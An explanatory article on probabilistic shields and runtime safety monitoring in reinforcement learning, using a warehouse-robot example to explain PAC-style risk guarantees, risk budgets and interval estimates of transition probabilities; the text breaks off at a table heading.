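# Probabilistic shields and statistical runtime monitoring under uncertain dynamics

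## What a probabilistic shield promises

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment, receives rewards, and gradually settles on a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action. Nothing in this method prevents the policy from choosing dangerous actions. Exploring means trying actions with unknown consequences, and subtracting reward for each accident discourages accidents but doesn't rule them out. A shield is a separate component that restricts or overrides the policy's actions while the system runs. A probabilistic shield allows an action only if the estimated chance of ending in an unsafe state is small enough.

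A learned policy is usually a neural network that nobody can verify in full, but a shield needs only a model of whatever matters for safety. That model can be far smaller than a model of the whole task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) reports a reduction of at least ten orders of magnitude in its experiments. Whatever the designer proves about the shield holds for any policy used with it.

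### A robot, a ramp and a corridor

Suppose a warehouse robot carries loads to a packing station. At one junction it can take a short ramp or a long, level corridor. The operator has logged 200 passes of the ramp, and the robot dropped its load in 4 of them. The operator will tolerate a 6% risk of a drop per pass.

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Here the states could be "at the junction with a load", "load delivered" and "load dropped", and the actions "ramp" and "corridor". The most important probability is that of moving from the junction to "load dropped" when the robot takes the ramp. Its true value is unknown, but the estimate from the log is 4/200, or 2%. In an MDP, the probability of each next state depends only on the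 current state and action. If heavy loads fall more often than light ones, a model whose states omit the weight can't represent the difference.

A safety specification defines precisely which states or sequences of states count as unsafe. For the robot, it is "never enter the state 'load dropped'". Specifications can also involve time, such as a rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Any violation of a safety specification shows up after finitely many steps, so a component that watches the system, called a runtime monitor, can detect it. A tilt sensor that beeps when the load starts to slide is a monitor, and it becomes part of a shield if the beep makes the robot back off the ramp.

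When a shield blocks an action, it substitutes a fallback action, which for the robot is taking the corridor. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) suggests braking or landing for a drone, or else whichever available action is safest. The fallback can be a whole second policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple linear controller that steers the system back into a region where the same controller can keep it indefinitely. Either kind of fallback needs its own safety case. If the robot also drops loads in the corridor, no shield at this junction can reduce the risk below the lower of the two drop rates.

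A pre-shield acts before the policy chooses and limits it to a list of permitted actions, so the ramp is never an option for the robot. A post-shield acts after the choice and replaces any action that isn't permitted, so if the policy chooses the ramp, the robot goes down the corridor instead. Post-shields are easy to attach to a finished policy because the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the agent may attribute to the ramp a reward that came from taking the corridor. An agent whose mistakes are always corrected may also never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that either kind of shield can be converted into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the permitted list for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield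 needs only a rule for choosing replacement actions to become a post-shield.

### Shields that forbid all risk

Early shields forbade every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built such shields, adapting the idea from work on reactive systems. Their construction ignores probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state from which the opponent can force the agent into an unsafe or already marked state, until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent in this region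 whatever the opponent does.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to two litres per second flow in while the valve is open, between zero and one flow out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres. The shield therefore intervenes while an overflow can still be prevented.

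Within the model, this is the best possible safety guarantee, because the agent never violates the specification and the shield never blocks an action unnecessarily. But Alshiekh and colleagues count every play in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the shield, so their theorem offers no protection if the inflow reaches three litres per second.

An absolute shield would forbid the robot from using the ramp, because the log contains four drops and the opponent can therefore choose a drop there. But a wheel can lock on a level floor too. Once the model admits even one conceivable drop in the corridor, the shield must also forbid the corridor, and the robot has no permitted action left. This problem is general in random environments, where, as Jansen and colleagues write, "policies satisfying the restrictions may not even exist". The modeller can delete the corridor drop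 from the model, but the guarantee then applies only to a corridor where drops cannot happen. Koenighofer and colleagues note the same dilemma with sensors, since a model in which they never fail is too optimistic and one in which they may fail at every step is useless.

Even where a zero-risk route exists, it can be longer than one with a small risk. In a small demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%. A shield with a risk threshold of zero sent the drone the long way round. With thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than it would have without a shield. It also learned faster and collected more reward than with a zero-risk shield or no shield. A single toy grid is little evidence about real drones, but it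 illustrates what a designer hopes to gain by tolerating a small risk.

### What is random in the guarantee

Once a shield tolerates some risk, "safe with probability 95%" becomes ambiguous, and the ambiguity is about what is random.

If the warehouse stays fixed and the robot takes the ramp repeatedly, the risk is the long-run fraction of passes that end in a drop. The only randomness is in future events. The operator wants the risk to be at most the risk threshold p, here 6%.

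The operator doesn't know this fraction and has only a log to estimate it from, and what the log contains depends partly on chance. If the true drop rate were 4%, about one log in ten would still show four drops or fewer in 200 passes, and a designer who took the observed 2% as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of two. The confidence level 1 − δ is the probability, over such random data, that the method produces a true bound. The bound computed from a particular log is either true or false, and δ limits how often the method produces a false one. This applies to every bound, whether it comes from an estimated model of the environment, a set of simulated runs or a record of past prediction errors.

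Some guarantees average over both kinds of chance. One is the standard guarantee of conformal prediction, a method that sets margins from past errors and requires roughly that old and new cases be interchangeable. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, explains that the guarantee's probability averages over the calibration data as well as the new case. Such an average can hide large differences between shields. If a company builds a shield in each of its 100 warehouses from the local log, an average drop risk of 6% could mean 2% in ninety warehouses and 42% in the other ten.

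Stating a risk bound and a confidence level separately is a stronger claim than stating only the average risk over possible logs. If the risk is at most p with confidence 1 − δ, then the average is at most p + δ, because a failure requires either misleading data or bad luck despite good data. In the other direction, an average of 6% implies only that at most half of all possible logs lead to a risk of 12% or more.

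In *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lee, Han and Chung (2026) measured the difference between a guarantee that holds on average over data sets and one that holds with a set confidence. Their filter caps a car's acceleration according to how hard the car ahead might brake, which it estimates from 10,000 sampled accelerations. The goal was at least an 80% probability of staying safe over ten time steps, with 85% confidence over the samples. They ran 10,000 simulated trials, each with fresh samples. With a margin that carried only the average guarantee, 52.23% of the trials met the 80% target. This is roughly what one should expect, since a method that meets its target on average will miss it on many individual data sets. When they set the margin at about the 99.2% point of the sorted samples instead of the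 97.8% point, 99.97% of the trials met the target.

This reduced the permitted acceleration by 0.54 m/s² on average. Planning for the hardest braking physically possible in the simulation, much as an absolute shield does, would have lowered it by a further 5.90 m/s². The jump from a required 85% to 99.97% suggests that the correction is cruder than it needs to be. The simulation also favored the method because it drew every acceleration independently from one fixed distribution, whereas a real driver who starts braking tends to keep braking.

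### The whole sentence

A complete guarantee therefore has to state p and δ separately, together with the horizon H (the number of future steps over which it counts the risk) and its assumptions. With a horizon added, the result that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has this form:

> With confidence at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the shield, any policy that obeys the shield has probability at most p of violating the safety specification within H steps. This guarantee assumes that the environment still follows the probabilities that produced the data and that the shield reads the state correctly.

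Statisticians call this two-layered form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For the robot, it means that with 95% confidence over the 200 logged passes, the probability of a drop on the next pass of the ramp is at most 6%, provided that the loads, wheels and ramp have not changed. The log contains 4 drops in 200 passes, which gives a 95% confidence interval that ends near 5%, below the 6% bound.

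Every part of the sentence is necessary. Without p, it would read "we are 95% confident that the robot is safe", which is consistent with any drop rate because nobody has stated how much risk counts as safe.

Without a stated confidence level, an estimate can be mistaken for a fact. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields that treat observed frequencies as exact with shields that allow for estimation error, in simulations of media streaming, a gridworld and the game Pacman. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields that treated frequencies as exact frequently missed the required safety level, often while their agents collected high rewards, whereas the shields that allowed for error met it. The individual rates are coarse because they come from fifteen evaluation episodes and three random seeds, but the direction of the difference is what the theory predicts.

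The 6% risk applies to a horizon of one pass. A robot that makes ten independent passes per shift at this risk drops something in 46% of shifts (1 − 0.94¹⁰), and over an unlimited period it will almost surely drop something. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions. A new kind of shrink-wrap on the pallets could make the 200 passes irrelevant, yet the stated guarantee would stay the same. The guarantee also covers only what the specification includes. If the specification requires only that the robot keep hold of its load, a robot that does so while rolling over someone's foot still meets it.

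### Adding up small risks

The step from one pass to a whole shift needs a rule for combining risks, and many proofs about shields rely on the same one, the union bound:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent.

Ten passes at 6% each thus carry a total risk of at most 60%. This bound is looser than the 46% above, but it still holds if one drop makes the next more likely, for example by leaving the ramp slippery. Designers mostly use the bound in reverse, choosing a total tolerance and dividing it up. For a run of T steps with a total tolerance of ε, Goodall and Belardinelli allow each step a risk of ε/T. For runs without a fixed end, they shrink the allowances so that their sum never exceeds ε. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply the same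 bound to intervals estimated from data. If a model contains ψ unknown transition probabilities, and each estimated interval misses its true value with probability at most τ, then all the intervals are right at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ. A model with more unknown probabilities therefore needs a smaller τ, and hence more data, for the same overall confidence.

Suppose the operator wants the 6% to cover a shift of ten passes. An equal split allows 0.6% per pass. The ramp's record of 4 drops in 200 is a rate of 2%, well above that limit, so the shield sends the robot down the corridor every time, although the ramp was acceptable when the 6% applied to a single pass. With an unequal split, if the corridor's risk is negligible, the robot could allocate most of the 6% to one trip over the ramp and take the corridor for the other nine.

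## Choosing permitted actions when the risks are known

On the short ramp, the robot either dropped its load during the pass or it didn't, so the shield could compare a single number with the risk threshold. More often, an action is dangerous because of where it leads, and its risk depends partly on what the agent does next. The designer then has to decide how to assign a risk to each action and how much risk to permit. This section assumes the transition probabilities are known, which makes both questions easier to follow.

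### The smallest achievable risk

Suppose the robot moves to a second warehouse, where the operator knows every probability exactly:

| State | Action | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junction | Corridor | 1% drop, otherwise delivery |
| Junction | Steep ramp | 10% shifted load, 90% steady load |
| Steady load | Finish slowly | 1% drop, otherwise delivery |
| Steady load | Finish at normal speed | 2% drop, otherwise delivery |
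| Shifted load | Stop and regrip | 30% drop, otherwise delivery |
| Shifted load | Drive on | 60% drop, otherwise delivery |

The steep ramp never causes a drop directly, so its risk depends on what the robot does afterwards. The usual assumption is that the robot will act as safely as it can from then on. The risk of a drop is then 30% with a shifted load and 1% with a steady load, so the risk of choosing the ramp is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%.

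An algorithm called value iteration does this calculation for all states and actions at once. Let Vₕ(s) be the smallest achievable probability of a violation within h steps of state s, and let Qₕ(s, a) be the same quantity when the agent's first action is a. Then:

V₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

Qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

Vₕ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the smallest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a

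The first round gives 1% for a steady load and 30% for a shifted one. It gives 0 for the ramp, because no drop can happen within one step of choosing it. The ramp's 3.9% appears only in the second round. Computation grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps, as Koenighofer and colleagues note, so a long horizon is practical if the model is small.

For a fixed horizon of h steps, h rounds give the exact risk. With no time limit, the values rise towards the true risk, so stopping early underestimates it and the shield could permit actions that are too risky. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which also gives an upper bound on each state's risk. They also require every state to have at least one action for which the average bound over the next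 states is no higher than the state's own bound, so that the shield always has an action to permit.

### Limits relative to the safest action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, the published version of a 2018 preprint, judge each action against the safest one available in the same state. Their shield permits action a in state s if

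k · Q(s, a) ≤ the smallest Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

where k is a number between 0 and 1. (They write δ for it, a letter that here already belongs to the confidence level.) With k = 1, only the safest actions pass. With k = 0, everything does. With k = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

The shield uses a relative rule, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available, because in some states every action is dangerous and a fixed threshold would forbid them all. This rule always permits the safest action. The shield therefore leaves the smallest achievable risks unchanged, so the designer can compute it for each state separately, in parallel, or only for the few states where it matters.

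The drawback is that k does not limit the absolute risk. With k = 0.5, the shield permits a 2% risk where the safest action carries 1%, and a 60% risk where the safest carries 30%. In the second warehouse, the shield therefore lets a robot with a shifted load drive on, although it will probably drop the load. Yet at the junction, the same shield blocks the ramp because its 3.9% risk is more than twice the corridor's 1%. If some action has no risk, the rule forbids every risky alternative for any k above zero.

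The factor of two also does not hold for a whole run. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. At each choice it can proceed safely or accept an extra 10% chance of failure. Accepting the extra risk once raises the total from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with k = 0.5 permits it both times. An agent that accepts it both times fails with probability 27.1%, more than double the 10% minimum.

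Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They also describe a stricter rule, which calculates each action's risk assuming the agent will behave as dangerously as possible afterwards, and permits only actions whose risk is within a fixed limit. This rule would bound the probability of a violation, but it can leave a state with no permitted action, and they feared it would restrict the agent too much.

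They tested the relative shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Leaving the dots out of the safety model cut their classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They learned the ghosts' habits from smaller mazes, treated the observed frequencies as exact, and computed the risk of capture within ten steps. The largest maze took about six hours. These are the averages over 300 training games:

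| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to fetch packages without colliding with other forklifts, and congestion was worst near the exit. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two, four or eight crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, 59% and 71% respectively, and the average score rose from −186 to 420. Shielding more crossings made little difference.

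The learner was simple, with only a handful of hand-picked features, and the shield clearly helped it. But a game of Pac-Man ends only when the player collects every dot or is caught by a ghost, so a win rate of 7% means that the shielded player was caught in 93% of games. In the largest maze, practically every game ended that way, so the better score in that maze must come from surviving longer and collecting more dots first. Jansen and colleagues attribute the low win rates to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to stop three or four ghosts from encircling the player. They also loosened the shield whenever learning stalled, so even the ratio k was not constant. The experiments are good evidence that shielding speeds up learning, but they don't establish any particular level of safety.

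Heck and colleagues later compared such shields with explicit limits on total risk. Each of their models had a policy with no risk, so the relative shield blocked every risky choice. They also tried an additive shield, which permits an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by no more than a set amount. In a power-management model with a total limit of 1%, the additive shield blocked nothing, and an agent trained only to maximize reward violated the specification with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

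### The same threshold in every state

The obvious fix is to permit an action only if its risk is at most a fixed threshold p. Koenighofer and colleagues favour this rule, measuring risk over the next h steps and applying the threshold separately in each state.

Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model in which the total risk may not exceed 10% over four steps, and the agent can take a certain risky action only once without exceeding that limit. When the agent wants to take this action in the second state, the shield could always permit it, permit it only if the agent hasn't already taken it, or never permit it. They would always permit it, because the agent can still stay within the limit if it acts safely afterwards. But they concede that, because the shield keeps no record of past actions, a shielded agent may take the risky action every time and violate the specification.

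They object that keeping a record restricts the agent because of risks it has already taken and survived. The objection has some merit, since a robot that has come down the ramp with a steady load is in no more danger than one that never used the ramp. If the operator cares about the danger at each moment, the right rule is a threshold that resets at each decision. But an operator who wants the whole shift to pass without a drop also has to account for the number of decisions.

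If each decision independently leads to a violation with probability p, the agent gets through one decision with probability 1 − p and through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n decisions independently has probability p of causing a violation, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The risk first exceeds 50% at the fourteenth decision. To keep the total risk for 20 decisions at 5%, p would have to be about 0.26%. Without independence, the formula is still an upper bound as long as each decision's probability of causing a violation is at most p given everything that happened before it.

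In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) divide the total risk tolerance in advance into a threshold for each step, as in their earlier shield, and train a backup policy purely for safety. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run is below the current step's threshold. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The total risk then stays within the tolerance if the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the shield computes the risks correctly.

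The guarantee holds, but an equal split can be even stricter here than on the short ramp. A tolerance of 5% over 20 steps allows only 0.25% per step, which rules out even the corridor, so the backup policy would control the robot at every step. The robot also can't carry unused allowance over to later steps, because their thresholds are already fixed.

### Carrying a risk budget

A threshold of 5% in every state would permit the steep ramp, whose risk is 3.9%. In one pass out of ten, however, the load would shift, and the robot's best action would then carry a 30% risk, so no action would meet the threshold. Permitting the ramp was still correct, because the 3.9% already included this 30% risk, weighted by its one-in-ten chance, but the shield doesn't record that the risk was accepted earlier.

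Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall add this record to the state. Each state s comes with a number q, the largest probability of a future violation that the agent may still incur, and q starts at the overall threshold p. At every step the agent chooses an action and also assigns a new budget q′ to each state that might follow. The choice must meet two conditions:

1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
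2. No next state receives a budget below its smallest achievable risk.

With a budget of 5% at the junction, the shield permits the ramp. If the robot chooses the ramp, it then needs a budget of at least 30% if the load has shifted and at least 1% if the load is steady. The weighted average of these two minimums is 3.9%, which is below 5%.

The robot can distribute the remaining 1.1 percentage points as it likes. If it assigns all of them to the steady load, that state's budget becomes (5% − 0.1 × 30%) / 0.9, or about 2.2%, which is enough to finish at normal speed. If it assigns them to the shifted load instead, the budget for that state becomes (5% − 0.9 × 1%) / 0.1 = 41%. Always driving on would exceed this budget because it carries a 60% risk, but policies may choose at random, so the robot could drive on about 37% of the time and regrip otherwise.

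A budget of this kind can rise as well as fall. It jumps from 5% to at least 30% when the load shifts, and only its average has to stay within the limit. The rule also prevents the accumulation of risk that led to 64%. If an agent with a 5% budget takes an action with an immediate 5% chance of failure and survives, it has no budget left and must avoid all further risk. Koenighofer and colleagues' objection applies in full, because a limit on the whole run restricts the agent's later actions even when the earlier risk caused no failure.

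Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses its actions and budgets from the current pair (s, q) has a probability of at most p of ever reaching an unsafe state. This holds during training as well as afterwards. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. From a safe state, the probability of a violation within zero steps is zero, so it cannot exceed q. If the probability of a violation within n steps is at most the budget for every state, then the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the new budgets over the next states, which the first condition keeps at or below q. This includes unsafe next states, where the probability of a violation is 100%, because the second condition forces their budgets to be 100%.

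They also show that, with exact risk values, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind whose total risk is at most p. If the designer has only upper bounds on the risk values, any loss of reward approaches zero as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p.

This appears to clash with a result of Heck and colleagues. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves unchanged every policy that already meets it. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and one that leads to certain failure, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would take the bad exit in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. When an agent in the first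 room heads for the bad exit, the shield cannot determine whether the agent would also have taken the bad exit in the second.

The budget shield avoids the problem by requiring the agent to assign a budget to each of the two rooms before chance picks one, for example 100% to the first and 0% to the second. If an existing policy doesn't output budgets, something else must supply them.

Heck and colleagues try several ways of filling it in. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that chance did not lead it to, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but lets some unacceptable ones through. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst, which keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a zero-risk shield did. A compromise works better. This shield goes through a log of the agent's past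 choices and permits them one at a time, as long as the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In a drone-delivery model with a limit of 20%, it permitted 66% of a reward-driven agent's choices, compared with 21% for a zero-risk shield, and the risk came to exactly 20%. The order of the log matters, because a useless choice that comes early can use up the risk allowance that a useful one needs.

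Budgets make learning harder because the agent has more to explore. The state now includes a continuous number, and each action comes with a budget for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured the effect in six simulated environments, ranging from a gridworld with 81 states to a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. They trained the shielded agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared them with agents trained with PPO alone and with two methods that build a safety constraint into the learning, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

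The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training in all six environments, and in the four gridworlds they reached or nearly reached the maximum reward. They learned slightly more slowly than PPO alone in most environments. They learned much more slowly in two environments where the agent must get past lava, because PPO alone headed straight for the goal. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to stay within the limits but earned far less reward. Since both seemed to do poorly with small limits, the researchers ran further tests with a limit of 50%. CPO then found the best policy in two of the simpler environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both.

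The comparison isn't quite even, because the shielded agents had the exact transition probabilities from the start, whereas the others had to learn about the dangers by encountering them. Part of the measured advantage therefore comes from knowing the model.

The theorem also assumes that every probability affecting safety is known. If loads on the steep ramp shifted in 20% of passes instead of 10%, the ramp's true risk would be 6.8%, but a shield built with the 10% figure would still permit it under a 5% risk budget. Some budget shields handle uncertain models, including the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and *ProSh* (2025), which needs no model in advance.

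## Building a shield from estimated transition probabilities

The operator of the second warehouse knew every transition probability exactly, but most operators have to estimate the probabilities from a log. To allow for estimation error, the designer uses the counts in the log to compute an interval for each probability that very likely contains its true value. The shield then assumes the least favourable probabilities within these intervals and permits an action only if its risk still meets the threshold.

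### From counts to intervals

In the first warehouse, the robot dropped its load in k = 4 of n = 200 passes of the short ramp, and the operator tolerates a 6% risk. To compute an interval for the true drop rate, the designer first chooses an error allowance τ, the largest acceptable probability that the interval misses that rate. Let τ be 5% for now.

The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general theorem about averages of bounded random quantities. It extends equally far on both sides of the observed frequency:

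half-width = √( ln(2/τ) / (2n) )

For the ramp, the half-width of the interval is √(ln 40 / 400), or 9.6 percentage points, so the upper limit is 11.6%. The lower limit would be negative, so it is set to zero. Halving the width takes four times as many passes.

The Clopper–Pearson interval makes use of the fact that each pass has only two outcomes, a drop or no drop. Its upper limit is the drop rate at which a log with four drops or fewer would have a probability of exactly τ/2. Its lower limit is the rate at which a log with four drops or more would have that probability. In general:

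lower limit = B(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

Here B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. If k = 0 the lower limit is 0, and if k = n the upper limit is 1. For the ramp, the interval runs from 0.5% to 5.0%.

Whether the robot may use the ramp therefore depends on the estimation method. The observed frequency of 2% and the Clopper–Pearson limit of 5.0% are both below the 6% threshold, so a shield that uses either permits the ramp, but a shield that uses the Hoeffding limit of 11.6% blocks it.

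Hoeffding's interval is valid but much wider than necessary. Its half-width doesn't depend on the observed frequency, so it has to be large enough for a true rate of 50%, where frequencies fluctuate most. Over 200 passes, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is 3.5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only 1.0 if it is 2%. This difference matters because safety models contain many rare failures. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared the available intervals and found Clopper–Pearson narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1. For probabilities near 50%, they prefer a corrected version of the Wilson score interval, another classical method. Most of the verification methods they reviewed used Hoeffding's interval.

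A realistic model has many transitions, so the designer uses the union bound and divides the total error δ among them. If the ramp is part of a model with 10,000 transitions and δ is 5%, each interval gets τ = 0.0005%. The upper limits for the ramp are then much higher:

| Basis for the drop rate | τ = 5% | τ = 0.0005% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed frequency | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson upper limit | 5.0% | 10.7% |
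| Hoeffding upper limit | 11.6% | 20.0% |

Both intervals now block the ramp. Although τ is 10,000 times smaller, the limits have only about doubled, because Hoeffding's formula depends on τ only through its logarithm, and Clopper–Pearson behaves similarly. If the robot kept dropping its load in 2% of passes, the Clopper–Pearson limit would fall below 6% after about 600 passes with this smaller τ, and the Hoeffding limit after about 4,000.

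The designer can also reserve the error allowance for the probabilities that need it. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that an action with only one possible outcome needs no interval, and that an action with two outcomes needs only one. If the drop rate lies between 0.5% and 5.0%, the delivery rate must lie between 95.0% and 99.5%. They also assign no allowance to probabilities that cannot affect the answer, such as those in a part of the model that the agent can never leave and where nothing unsafe can happen. Together with better intervals, such measures reduced the number of samples in their experiments by up to two orders of magnitude.

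### From intervals to permitted actions

An interval MDP is an MDP with an interval in place of each transition probability. It is the simplest kind of robust MDP, a model that gives each action a set of possible probability distributions. The algorithm computes the worst-case risk as if an opponent chose the probabilities from within the intervals. The outcome is still random, so this opponent is weaker than the one an absolute shield guards against, who can choose the outcome itself.

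Value iteration needs one change. The ordinary average over the next states becomes the largest average that the intervals allow:

Qₕ(s, a) = the largest possible Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₋₁(s′), with every P(s′ | s, a) inside its interval

The probabilities for each action must add up to 1, so the opponent cannot raise all of them. The algorithm first gives every next state its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability in order of danger, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each one up to its upper limit before moving on. This adds little computation to ordinary value iteration, and standard verification programs such as PRISM and Storm can do it.

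Suppose the operator of the second warehouse doesn't know the probabilities but has logged 1,000 attempts at each of the six actions, and that the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities. Every action has two outcomes, so six intervals are enough, each with an error allowance of 5%/6. The Clopper–Pearson upper limits are 12.8% for a shifted load on the steep ramp, 34.0% for a drop after stopping to regrip, and 2.16% for a drop after finishing slowly with a steady load. The worst-case risk of the steep ramp is therefore

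0.128 × 34.0% + 0.872 × 2.16% ≈ 6.2%

The steep ramp's true risk is 3.9%, so with a threshold of 5%, a shield that knew the probabilities would permit it. This shield blocks it, and the robot has to take the corridor, which has a worst-case risk of 2.16%. With 10,000 attempts at each action and the same frequencies, the ramp's worst-case risk would be about 4.5%, and the shield would permit it at the same threshold.

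The worst case is pessimistic because the opponent can push every probability to its least favourable limit at once, although the estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If the load shifts more easily because the floor is wet, drops in the corridor probably become more frequent too, but an interval MDP cannot represent this link. Models with such links exist, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note in their work on robust shields that finding the best policy for them is NP-hard in general. Treating every action separately keeps the computation fast and errs on the safe side.

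If every interval contains the true probability, the real environment is one of the opponent's options, so a risk limit that holds for every option also holds in the real environment. This argument is the core of the soundness theorem by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which proves that a shielded policy stays within p with confidence 1 − δ, as long as the environment has not changed. Their shield keeps a risk budget and updates it using worst-case averages, so the limit p applies to the whole run. If even the safest policy has a worst-case risk above p at the start, they need more data before they can build the shield.

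As with known probabilities, the reward lost to the shield approaches zero as the bounds tighten. One form of the result for estimated models depends on how long the agent might take, on average, to reach either a violation or permanent safety. The general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the size of the model, so it helps little in deciding how much data to collect.

### Transitions that never appear in the data

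If the robot had dropped nothing in its n = 200 passes of the short ramp, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the drop probability would be 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n), which is 1.8% for τ = 5%. After 20,000 passes without a drop, it would be about 0.02%. The limit keeps falling as n grows but never reaches zero, so we can't prove from a log of any length that drops are impossible.

Over a short horizon, a tiny probability adds only a tiny risk, but without a time limit, the risk can depend entirely on whether that probability is tiny or zero. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has only ever landed tails. If the coin can land heads, it will eventually do so with probability 1, and if it can't, the probability is 0. No finite run of tails can show which is true.

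Unseen transitions are also a problem when the designer doesn't know where an action can lead. For the original log, the lower limits are 95.0% for a delivery and 0.5% for a drop, which leaves about 4.5% unassigned. If the opponent may add new transitions, it can assign this 4.5% to the most dangerous states in the model, such as one where the robot has tipped over onto a worker, although no robot has ever done this.

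A common solution is to assume that the designer knows the transition graph, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This is reasonable for a robot that can only move between neighbouring cells of a grid. However, the guarantee does not cover any transition that the designer forgot.

The other common assumption is a known minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. If p_min is 1%, a transition with that probability has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of going unobserved in 200 passes, but only a 0.004% chance in 1,000. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply a stricter test, which adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the observed transitions. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains, so no other transition can exist. For the ramp, the sum is about 95.5%, and raising it above 99% would take more than 3,000 passes at the same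 drop rate.

If the transition graph is unknown, the designer must also divide the error among all conceivable transitions. One test environment used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a gridworld with 225 cells and five actions. It has 225² × 5 = 253,125 conceivable transitions, although in most cells an action can lead to at most five other cells.

Neither assumption comes from the data, and a minimum probability is hard to justify for the failures that matter most. If the designer wants to allow for transitions as rare as one in a million, the test on the lower limits needs about 3.7 million samples of an action even in the easiest case, where every sample has the same outcome and τ is as large as 5%. A larger p_min needs less data, but the designer must then assume that accidents rarer than p_min cannot happen.

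### Data from a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields both with a known graph and with a known minimum probability. They used three environments in two versions each and set the total confidence level to 95%:

| Environment | States in the model | What counts as a violation | Risk limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
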